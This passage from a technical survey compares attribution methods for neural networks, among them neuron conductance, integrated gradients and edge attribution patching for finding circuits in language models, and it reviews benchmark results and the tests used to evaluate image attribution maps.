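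Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje ran a different ablation test, on a network that recognises MNIST handwritten digits. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those for a black image and reset them to their black-image values. They then measured the error between the sum of those neurons' scores and the resulting change in output, so a lower value is better.

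| Mean absolute error | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Neuron integrated gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| One gradient × difference from black image | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

DeepLIFT did clearly better, but only with its default rule for fully connected layers. Without that rule, it performed about as well as the other methods. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for ten steps of neuron integrated gradients, although more efficient batching would narrow that gap. Integrating along the path did no better than using a single gradient in this comparison. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because a single gradient is vulnerable to saturation.

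### The curved path or a straight one

None of these tests included the obvious alternative to conductance, which is to apply IG directly to the hidden layer as if it were the input. The activations then move in a straight line from their baseline values to their final ones. In the example, both activations equal β at position β, both gradients are β, and each neuron gets an attribution of ½.

| | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
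|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance (curved path) | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |
| Total change × average gradient | ½ | ⅓ | 5/6 |
| Straight line in the hidden layer | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Each neuron moved alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row follows the formula that Arora and colleagues give for the straight-line method. As written, the formula moves one neuron from its baseline value to its final value while the other neurons in the layer stay at their final values. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral therefore equals the effect of patching that neuron. Both neurons get 1, since resetting either one to 0 makes the output 0. The scores count the interaction twice, so they violate completeness.

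The main argument for the curved path is that it contains only activations that the network produces for some input. In the example, h₁ is always the square of h₂, so no input can produce the point (½, ½) on the straight line. The later layers' response to that point may have nothing to do with how the network works. This advantage is only relative, because the inputs that produce the curved path are themselves blends, such as dimmed photographs. Conductance also agrees with IG, so a user can divide a pixel's attribution among the neurons that carried it, which the straight line does not allow.

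One objection to the curved path is that a neuron's score depends on when its activation changes. When the output is the product of two activations, the neuron that changes later gets more credit, because the other is already large by then. If h₁ were √x instead of x², it would change earlier, and its conductance would fall from ⅔ to ⅓, while that of h₂ would rise from ⅓ to ⅔. Yet the activations at the baseline and at the input would stay the same, as would the way the network uses them.

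When the hidden neurons are treated as the inputs, conductance also violates axioms that the straight line satisfies. Symmetry requires equal scores for h₁ and h₂, because the function h₁h₂ is symmetric and both neurons go from 0 to 1. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the curved path may also be non-monotone. For example, if h₁ = 4x(1 − x), it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The conductance of h₁ is then −⅔ and that of h₂ is ⅔, although the output is 0 at both ends of the path. The activation of h₁ is also the same at both ends, so patching it with its baseline value would change nothing. The straight line gives both neurons 0. Lundstrom and colleagues think conductance shows that non-monotone paths can be useful, but their axiom of non-decreasing positivity rules out a score of −⅔ here.

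Conductance shows how the neurons carried the effect of a gradual change in the input, so it suits a user who has accepted IG for the input and wants to look inside the network. The straight-line path divides up what the later layers do with the difference between two sets of activations, whatever produced them. It fits better when the hidden layer itself is the object of study, as in Apollo Research's argument about rotating the coordinates. The method in the last row of the table is the most direct way to predict the effect of changing one neuron, because it computes that effect.

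Later papers often blur the distinction. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes conductance as integrating along a straight line from a reference activation to the actual one. It traces work on "knowledge neurons", which appear to store facts in language models, back to conductance. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) uses the same work to find neurons in Llama 3 that help predict a noun or a verb, by varying each neuron's own value. When a paper applies "integrated gradients" to neurons, readers have to check the formula to know which path it means.

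### Later uses

Captum, a widely used attribution library, now includes Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje's form of conductance. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses it to measure how much each position in a text matters at each layer of a language model, and *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) uses it to choose between models that handle both images and text. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) builds on internal influence, averaging gradients over a straight line of inputs to trace how information moves through a language model.

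In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024), Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues applied neuron integrated gradients to MonoBERT, a model that judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They looked for a baseline that removed the signal of relevance. Replacing every token with a padding token cut the average gap between the probabilities of "relevant" and "not relevant" to 0.21, compared with 0.67 for vectors of zeros. Removing the 1% of neurons with the highest scores for "not relevant" lowered ranking quality by 52% on the dataset used to score the neurons and by an average of 48% on five others. Removing the top 1% for "relevant" lowered it by only about 9%, and removing random neurons from the same layers barely changed it.

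Random neurons are a weak comparison, so the experiment shows that the scores identify important neurons but not that the change in activation is the right multiplier. The same applies to Lundstrom and colleagues' pruning of ResNet-152. Removing the neurons with the highest average conductance destroyed accuracy much faster than random removal in a convolutional layer, but the order of removal made little difference in a dense layer near the output.

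Lundstrom and colleagues also adapted conductance to one region of an image. They replace the change in the neuron's activation at each step with the change that would occur if only that region's pixels changed. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they scored the neurons for the region around the right-hand light and removed the top 1%. The IG map then shifted to the left-hand light, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. When they instead removed the top 1% ranked by ordinary conductance, the map scattered and the confidence fell to 0.939.

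*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) extended IG to the hidden layers of ResNet-50 and scored its channels on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The scores were often negative, although ReLU activations never are, so a strongly active channel can count against the predicted class. At every layer, the scores were concentrated on fewer channels than the activations were. Melander and colleagues then grouped channels that tend to contribute together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely tied to the class "black widow", greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that class and left other classes largely intact. Achieving the same effect with groups based on activations required removing more channels.

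Integration does not always work better on neurons, however. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They compared the straight-line method, using ten gradients, with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers and needs only one gradient. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly, with every other neuron held at its average activation. The straight-line method needed more neurons to do as well. The researchers did not test conductance, which they consider arguably the most principled way to apply IG inside a network, and they regret that recent benchmarks leave it out.

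## Scoring the edges inside language models

A circuit is a small set of edges that accounts for most of a language model's performance on a particular task. To find one, researchers score every edge, keep the edges with the largest scores, and check how well the model still performs when they corrupt all the others. Scoring edges is harder than scoring the neurons of one layer because the same effect can pass along several edges in turn, so it is not obvious which scores should add up to the change in output.

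### Patching one edge at a time

For an edge from component u to component v, let zᵤ be u's output on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted one. Activation patching replaces zᵤ with z′ᵤ in the sum that v reads from the residual stream, while u's other edges keep their clean values. The edge's score is the resulting drop in a metric M, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

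Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) patches in the other direction, inserting clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether one activation is enough to restore the right answer. Inserting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the model can still give the right answer without the clean activation.

Either way, the amount of computation depends on the number of edges. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Every head has separate query, key and value inputs, and each input receives one edge from the embeddings and one from every earlier component. The total of 32,491 edges consists of 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. The computation grows quickly with model size, since a larger model has more edges and each pass takes longer.

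Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all these runs with one gradient. Writing xᵥ for the input to v,

EAP(u→v) = (zᵤ − z′ᵤ) · ∂M/∂xᵥ,

where the gradient comes from the clean prompt and the dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For a similar problem, scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times. In Nanda's experience the estimate is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

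Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared EAP with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The two matched weakly, with an R² of 0.27. They conclude from the slope of their line of best fit, 0.531, that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are. But an R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, which is almost equal to the slope, so the two sets of scores must have about the same spread. The low slope therefore reflects scatter more than a general tendency to exaggerate. EAP did overestimate the outlying edges they examined, where the metric levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value.

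A toy model with three edges shows how such errors arise. The embedding is a single number e, which is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. Component A reads e and adds a = e² to the residual stream. The output reads the sum r = e + a, and the metric M = r² rises from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 4 on the clean one. The edges run from the input to A, from the input to the output, and from A to the output. Patching any one of them lowers r from 2 to 1, so M falls by 3. EAP uses the gradient at the clean prompt, which is 4 at the output's input and 8 at A's input. It therefore assigns a score of 4 to each edge into the output and 8 to the edge into A.

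### What EAP-IG adds up to

EAP cannot use one popular metric at all, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original ones. The divergence is 0 when nothing has been patched and can never be lower, so its gradient there is 0 for every edge. EAP-IG avoids the problem by averaging gradients over m blends of the two prompts:

EAP-IG(u→v) = (zᵤ − z′ᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M/∂xᵥ(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)),  for k = 1 to m,

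where e and e′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. Hanna and colleagues write the formula with a loss, L = −M, which gives the same number.

The formula multiplies the total change in u's output by an average gradient. For edges that leave the embeddings, this is ordinary IG, because the embeddings move in a straight line at a steady rate. The gradient with respect to the embeddings is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs that receive them, so the scores of these edges add up to the change in M, apart from the numerical error from using m steps.

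Deeper in the model, activations change at uneven rates, so completeness generally fails for the same reason it fails when a neuron's gradient is averaged separately from its change in activation. In the toy model, the gradient with respect to the output node's input is 2(α + α²), which averages 5/3 over the path. The edge from the input to A scores 7/3 and the edge from the input to the output scores 5/3, which add up to the correct total of 4. But the two edges into the output score 5/3 each, for a total of only 10/3. More integration steps would not fix this, because these scores come from exact integrals.

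Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library whose recommended method is EAP-IG, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They state that EAP-IG satisfies IG's completeness and sensitivity axioms. Sensitivity requires that a feature receive a nonzero score if it alone is responsible for a change in output.

Both claims are false for Hanna and colleagues' formula, as a model with a single chain shows. Suppose a component computes h = e² and the metric is M = h² − ⅔h. As e goes from 0 to 1, M rises by ⅓, and the whole effect passes along the edge from h to the output. At e = α, the gradient on that edge is 2α² − ⅔, which averages 0 as α goes from 0 to 1. EAP-IG therefore gives the only edge into the output a score of 0.

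Seth and colleagues print a slightly different equation, which moves the input of v itself in a straight line instead of moving the embeddings. Read literally, it gives the right answer of ⅓ here, and the scores of all edges into one component add up to the effect of corrupting that component's whole input. But completeness still fails across the model. In the toy model, the edge from the input to A gets 3 and the edge from the input to the output gets 2, for a total of 5 instead of 4. This version would also need separate runs for different components, which would defeat the purpose of scoring them all at once.

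### Multiplying at every step

The remedy is the one that conductance uses for neurons, which is to multiply each gradient by the change in activation over the same step:

S(u→v) = ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂xᵥ · dzᵤ/dα dα ≈ Σₖ ∂M/∂xᵥ(αₖ) · (zᵤ(αₖ) − zᵤ(αₖ₋₁)).

For any set of edges that separates earlier components from later ones, these stepwise scores add up to the change in M. To prove this, we divide the components into an earlier group that contains the embeddings and a later group that contains the output, with no edge running from the later group to the earlier one.

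1. The later group receives information about the prompt only along the edges that cross the division. M is therefore a function of the values on those edges.
2. A small change in the value on a crossing edge u→v changes v's input by the same amount, so M responds at the rate ∂M/∂xᵥ.
3. By the chain rule, dM/dα is the sum of ∂M/∂xᵥ · dzᵤ/dα over the crossing edges.
4. Integrating from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the change in M on one side and the sum of the stepwise scores on the other.

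The proof requires the same conditions as completeness for IG. The division does not have to fall between two layers, and edges that skip many layers count like any others.

Every component between the embeddings and the output therefore passes on as much credit as it receives. Moving one component from the later group to the earlier one replaces its incoming edges with its outgoing edges without changing the total. In the toy model, A receives 7/3 and passes on 7/3, whereas with EAP-IG it receives 7/3 and passes on 5/3. Under either method, the scores of all the edges in a model do not add up to the change in M, because an effect that passes along several edges counts once on each.

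Stepwise scores need the same forward and backward passes as EAP-IG. The only extra work is recording the activations at each step and multiplying before averaging instead of after. As with conductance, the sums are only approximate with few steps.

In their work on the variance of circuits, Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that stepwise weighting ranks separate branches of a sum correctly, which supports it in theory. However, the gradient-based edge methods in Hanna and colleagues' experiments and in the main 2025 benchmark all multiply gradients by the total change, so those results do not show whether stepwise weighting finds better circuits.

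### Other paths between the two prompts

EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted embeddings and computes all later activations from the blend. Marks and colleagues blend the activations of one sublayer at a time, such as all the attention heads in a layer, while the rest of the model starts from the clean prompt. Those activations then move in a straight line, so the scores of the edges that leave a sublayer add up to the effect of corrupting the whole sublayer. This gives each sublayer its own form of completeness. The number of forward passes grows with the depth of the model.

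Miller and colleagues' code blends every component's output with its corrupted value at the same time, which takes only m passes. But a late component then receives inputs that earlier blending has already shifted towards the corrupted prompt, and the code blends its output again. Its activation therefore doesn't move in a straight line, although the formula still multiplies by the total change.

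Hanna and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, the Clean-Corrupted baseline, which averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts and uses no blends. The table gives the exact scores for the toy model, where the change in M is 4.

| Method | Input→A | Input→output | A→output | Sum leaving the input | Sum entering the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
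| EAP | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| EAP-IG | 2.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Stepwise weighting | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 4 | 4 |
| One sublayer at a time (Marks) | 2.33 | 1.67 | 3 | 4 | 4.67 |
| All components at once (Miller) | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.17 | 3 |
| Clean-Corrupted | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Activation patching itself violates completeness, because it counts the interaction between e and a once for each edge. A method therefore cannot both predict the effect of patching single edges and divide up the total. In the toy model, Marks and colleagues' variant predicts the effect of patching the last edge exactly, and stepwise weighting gives the right totals.

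In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) change the path itself. On a task about identifying names, they found that the gradients used by EAP-IG were close to zero over the first and last fifth of the path. EAP-GP starts from the clean activation and at each step moves in the direction that brings the model's output most quickly towards its output on the corrupted prompt. According to Seth and colleagues, this requires about twice as much computation as EAP-IG with the same number of steps. EAP-GP improved faithfulness by up to 17.7% over earlier methods on six datasets.

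Zero gradients are less harmful than this motivation suggests. If every gradient is zero on part of the path, some of the few gradient readings are wasted, but all the scores shrink by the same proportion and the ranking does not change. A plateau can distort the ranking only if some edges still have nonzero gradients there, as pixels do in images.

EAP-GP doesn't restore completeness either. Its path is curved, but its formula still multiplies the total change by the average gradient, so the scores can fail to add up even at the embeddings. The path also need not end at the corrupted activation. Each step has length 1, so if the two activations are 20 units apart, five steps can't cover the distance. The path can also stall at a different activation that produces the same output.

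### Attributions from one layer to the next

Apollo Research scores connections without using the model's final output. For each feature in one layer, it applies IG with the features of an earlier layer as the inputs. The attributions for each target feature add up to the change in that feature. This measures how strongly two features interact, but a strong interaction may have no effect on the task, because later layers may not use the target feature.

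Integrated gradients is efficient when there are many pairs of features to score. For two layers with d features each, removing one interaction at a time takes about d² forward passes. Integrated gradients takes about d backward passes per step along the path, because one backward pass gives the attributions from every source feature to one target feature.

The baselines of different layers can conflict. Suppose the baseline is zero in every layer and a layer applies the sigmoid function, which turns 0 into ½. The attributions then add up to the target's activation minus ½, although the target's own baseline is 0. Average activations can conflict too, because a nonlinear layer generally doesn't turn the average of its inputs into the average of its outputs. Pairs of prompts avoid the conflict because the corrupted activations used as baselines all come from the same run.

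Apollo Research combines scores from many inputs using the root mean square, which avoids cancellation but also favours rare, strong effects. An edge that contributes 10 on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the rest scores 1, the same as an edge that contributes 1 on every prompt, although its plain average is only 0.1. This suits Apollo Research's aim of finding any connection that matters, even if it matters for only a few inputs. Apollo Research explains that a single input is not enough, because the relevant direction in a layer is then trivially the direction of that input's activation vector.

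### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits found with EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching. They built each circuit backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit. They then corrupted all edges outside the circuit. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model on clean prompts, and 0 means it does no better than the whole model on corrupted prompts. They aimed for a faithfulness of at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges.

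| Task | What the model should predict | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Which of two people receives something | Patching soon passes 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | The stereotyped pronoun for a profession | Patching is ahead up to 500 edges; the others still pass 0.8 |
| Greater-than | An end year later than the start year | EAP-IG beats EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
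| Capital–country | The country for a capital city | EAP-IG beats EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | A singular or plural verb | EAP stays at zero until 1,000 edges; EAP-IG does far better |
| Hypernymy | A category, such as gems for diamonds | EAP-IG with the divergence metric reaches 1 at 2,000 edges; EAP gets halfway |

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block. Many of the heads it selected had no route back to the input, and removing these heads left its circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty. In tests on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task, EAP-IG again did better wherever there was a visible difference.

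Activation patching measures the effect that the other methods estimate, but it did not always produce the best circuit. On hypernymy, neither of its circuits became as faithful as the best EAP-IG circuit. Activation patching tests each edge while all the others are intact, whereas the faithfulness test corrupts thousands of edges together. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may score high partly because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

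The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG succeeds because it predicts patching effects more accurately than EAP. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But the two methods had nearly the same average error, and EAP's ranking of all the edges agreed better with the ranking from patching.

These findings are compatible because the correlation depends mainly on the few edges with large effects, while agreement between complete rankings depends mainly on the order of the tens of thousands with almost no effect. Hanna and colleagues also compared only the top of each list and found that EAP-IG shared more edges with patching in roughly the top 50, but not in longer lists. A few well-placed edges, such as the one into the first MLP block, seem to account for the difference.

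### How accurate does the integral need to be?

Hanna and colleagues varied the number of steps from 2 to 50 on three of the tasks. With two steps, the circuit for the greater-than task was unfaithful. With three or more, all the circuits had similar, high faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues chose five steps, far fewer than IG often needs on images, to leave a margin for error.

They suggest two possible reasons. An accurate integral may be unimportant for finding circuits, or the integral may be easier to compute because two similar prompts are much closer together than a photograph and a black image. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it measured the faithfulness of the circuits and not how fast the scores converged.

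Results from the Clean-Corrupted baseline tentatively favor the first explanation. With gradients from only the two ends of the path, it did about as well as five-step EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. It also did better than two-step EAP-IG, which takes its gradients at the midpoint and the clean prompt. So the position of the gradients seems to matter more than their number, at least when there are only two.

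This baseline is also the coarsest form of stepwise weighting, with a single step from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The change over that step is the total change, so averaging the gradients at its two ends gives exactly the Clean-Corrupted score. EAP-IG with the same averaging rule gives the same result. The two methods differ only when gradients are also taken at points in between, in which case stepwise weighting approaches scores that add up and EAP-IG does not.

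A circuit depends only on which edges score highest, so errors that leave those edges at the top don't change it. A second gradient probably helps mainly because an important edge whose gradient is zero at the clean prompt no longer scores zero. Both the accuracy of the integral and the multiplier matter if a user wants to estimate what share of the change in output passed through an edge, but Hanna and colleagues' experiments did not test that use.

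### The benchmark of 2025

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides a common test using four language models and four types of task: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. It measures faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the results with two metrics. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and is higher for circuits that perform the task well. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes, with 0 being the best score.

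| CMD, lower is better | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 2B | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 8B | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
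| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Science (easy), Gemma-2 2B | – | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Science (easy), Llama-3.1 8B | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Science (hard), Llama-3.1 8B | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The last column is Marks and colleagues' variant. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best on average on both summaries. On CMD, however, its lead over EAP comes entirely from one row, the indirect-object task on Qwen. Over all eleven rows, EAP-IG averages 0.068 and EAP averages 0.075, but without that row EAP leads with 0.068 to EAP-IG's 0.073. EAP-IG scores better on four rows, EAP scores better on three, and they tie on the other four.

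The benchmark also measures something different from Hanna and colleagues' tests. Both of its summary scores are areas computed over a linear scale of circuit size, so circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for 90% of the range. A method could be much better at finding circuits with 1–2% of the edges without scoring much better on CMD.

Exact patching did worst of the four methods on both Qwen tasks. It was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the result. They also note that it scores each edge separately, so it may not predict what happens when many edges change together. This casts doubt on judging edge scores by their agreement with patching, since scores that match each edge's effect perfectly can still lead to a poor combination of edges.

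### Newer scoring methods

Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) keeps the multiplier but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network by fixed rules. These rules can conserve the total from layer to layer, as stepwise weighting does through the chain rule. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the indirect-object task, RelP's correlation with real patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary one-gradient estimate. This comparison did not include EAP-IG. Arora and colleagues replaced IG with RelP in the benchmark's code and report that it works well for edges between whole components.

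*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which summarises a competition on the benchmark, reports particularly good results from averaging the scores of several methods and from removing components whose contribution was unstable.

As of September 2026, the top entry on the benchmark's official leaderboard was *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns its edge scores by training. It gives every edge a weight between 0 (corrupted) and 1 (clean). Each training step chooses at random how many edges may stay clean, then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its behaviour.

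The full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, so if the leaderboard score is an average CPR, as it appears to be, the circuits separate right from wrong answers several times more strongly than the full model does. They probably do so by leaving out edges that work against the right answer. Such circuits are useful for finding the edges that help, but they aren't faithful copies of the model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and depends mostly on large circuits. They propose another measure, compactness, which gives more weight to small circuits. On that measure, their method was ahead of IG or close behind it, depending on the type of component.

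The method has an exact link to path weights. At the start of training all scores are equal, so every edge has the same weight t, and choosing the number of clean edges at random amounts to choosing t at random. The weights come from a sigmoid function of the scores, whose slope at that point is t(1 − t). A gradient at position t therefore counts in proportion to t(1 − t), and scaling this to average 1 gives

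g(t) = 6t(1 − t).

The expected result of the first step of plain gradient descent is therefore IG with a path weight that is 1.5 in the middle and 0 at both ends, minus the average over all edges. If training draws circuit sizes from a log-uniform distribution, which favours small circuits, the path weight becomes 2(1 − t) and is largest at the corrupted end. This version gave better compactness than IG but somewhat worse CPR. The path weight may not be the reason, since the link holds only for the first step and training continues for hundreds more.

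Without the extra path weight and the subtraction, the method would be ordinary IG with the edges' weights as its inputs. These weights move in a straight line, although the activations do not. Completeness would then mean that the scores add up to the change in output from changing all edges at once, even those that lie one behind another. If the toy model has weights on its components instead of its edges, the embedding gets 19/6 and A gets 5/6, which sum to 4.

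### Do different methods find the same circuit?

Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP on six tasks and five models, scoring whole components and single MLP neurons instead of edges. They kept the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples and defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. These shared components made up 88.6% of a typical example's circuit with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For neurons, the figures were only 3.9% and 4.5%.

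The consistent circuits were not specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components, compared with 5.4 points for RelP. EAP-IG selected many MLP blocks, which made up over 90% of its circuits in the two Gemma models, and it selected the same blocks across tasks.

Li and Subramani found that the choice of scoring method affected circuits more than the choice of task. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit. The overlap averaged 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks, but was only 0.23 for EAP-IG and RelP circuits of the same task. These results concern components, so they may not carry over exactly to edges. But a difference this large makes it risky to describe a circuit from one scoring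 method as the mechanism the model uses.

The choice of prompts adds further uncertainty. *Beyond Patching* argues that every method based on pairs of prompts makes the circuit depend on how researchers corrupted the prompt, and cites evidence that different corruptions of the same task give different circuits. Its alternative scores components without corrupted prompts. It collects gradients with respect to the model's parameters over many paraphrases, finds the directions they share, and ranks attention heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks with GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, this method matched or outperformed the EAP family. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its ten top-ranked heads all belonged to the circuit that researchers had earlier worked out by hand.

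## Testing the attributions

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a trained image classifier, so researchers test attribution maps indirectly. They remove the pixels with the highest attributions, compare the map with the outline of the object, or change the image slightly and see how much the map changes. The same map can do very well on one test and badly on another.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares six methods on six ImageNet classifiers, three of them transformers. The path methods took 200 steps from a black image. SmoothGrad, the only method without a path, averages the gradients at 50 noisy copies of the image. These are the results for one transformer, ViT-Base.

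| | IG | SmoothGrad | Blur IG | Guided IG | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.535 | 0.367 | 0.569 | 0.493 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.649 | 0.798 | 0.654 | 0.795 | 0.494 | 0.490 |
| Overlap with the object (higher) | 0.054 | 0.115 | 0.066 | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.120 |
| Pixel accuracy (higher) | 0.694 | 0.711 | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.705 |
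| Largest change in the map (lower) | 0.4678 | 0.0452 | 0.0652 | 0.2167 | 0.0093 | 0.0003 |
| Largest relative change (lower) | 20.6 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 20.3 | 15.9 | 4.9 |
| Noise score (higher) | 7.2 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 19.3 |

IDGI, which divides each change in output in proportion to squared gradients, nearly ties for first place on insertion and comes last on overlap.

### Insertion and deletion

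Insertion restores pixels to an empty or blurred image in order of attribution, and deletion removes them in the same order. Each test's score is the network's average confidence as the pixels are restored or removed.

Both tests use only the pixels' ranking by attribution, so squaring every attribution in a non-negative map would change neither score. On these two tests and a related one that tracks accuracy, ERIG beat the best other method by an average of 0.44%. Without one result, an insertion score of 0.412 on MobileNetV4 against 0.356 for Guided IG, ERIG would trail by about 0.4%.

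The two tests also differ when evidence is redundant, because insertion requires a method to find only one sufficient piece of evidence, while deletion requires it to find every copy. Suppose F = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), with a third feature x₃ that has no effect, all inputs at 1 and all baseline values at 0. The ranking x₁, x₃, x₂ gets a perfect insertion score, because the output reaches 1 as soon as x₁ is restored. Its deletion score is the worst possible, because the output stays at 1 until x₂ is removed last.

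A method's score also depends on how the test treats the signs of attributions. In Murphy and Shrestha's comparison on ResNet-50, Blur IG came first of eight methods when pixels were ranked by the absolute value of their attributions, but fifth when only positive attributions were counted. Ranking by absolute value mixes pixels that count against the class with pixels that support it, so a score is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which ranking they used.

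### Overlap with the object

To measure overlap, the ERIG paper scales each map to run from 0 to 1 and marks the pixels above a threshold. It then divides the number of pixels in both the marked area and the labelled object by the number in at least one of them. The score is the average over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

This procedure penalises concentrated maps even when their peaks lie on the object. Suppose the object covers 100 pixels and two maps put all their attribution on it. In the first map, every object pixel has a value of 1, and the overlap is 1. In the second, one object pixel has a value of 100 and the other 99 have a value of 1. After scaling, those 99 pixels have a value of 0.01, which is below the lowest threshold, so only one pixel is marked and the overlap is 0.01.

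IDGI's maps have tall peaks, so its score of 0.007 doesn't show that its attributions miss the object. According to the paper, gradient noise in the peaks causes the low score. That may be right, but this test doesn't distinguish a peak on the object from one beside it. Measures without thresholds avoid this problem. For example, Murphy and Shrestha report the share of positive attribution that falls on the object, though they did not test IDGI.

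The score also favours large marked areas. IDGI marks so few pixels that its pixel accuracy (the share of pixels correctly sorted into object and background) should be close to the background's share of the image. That share is about 70% for ViT-Base, so the object fills about 30%. Marking the whole image would then give an overlap of about 0.30, more than twice the best score in the table.

This casts doubt on the apparent success of the signed version of ERIG. On ViT-Base it raised the overlap from 0.120 to 0.184, but pixel accuracy fell from 0.705 to 0.513. Marking half the pixels at random would give an overlap of about 0.23 and an accuracy of 0.50, so much of the gain may come from marking more of the image. Ordinary ERIG does better on this check. Its accuracy is slightly above that of an empty marking, which means that more than half of the pixels it marks lie on the object.

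Every overlap test assumes that the network uses the object. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise shapes and other figures against textured backgrounds. When every figure appeared equally often with every background, 95% of IG's attribution in a convolutional network fell inside the figure. When some figures appeared mostly with certain backgrounds, the share fell to 53%. The network had come to rely on the background, so in this case low overlap was a sign that the attributions were right. The share fell by almost the same amount for DeepLIFT and gradient × input.

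### Stability under small changes

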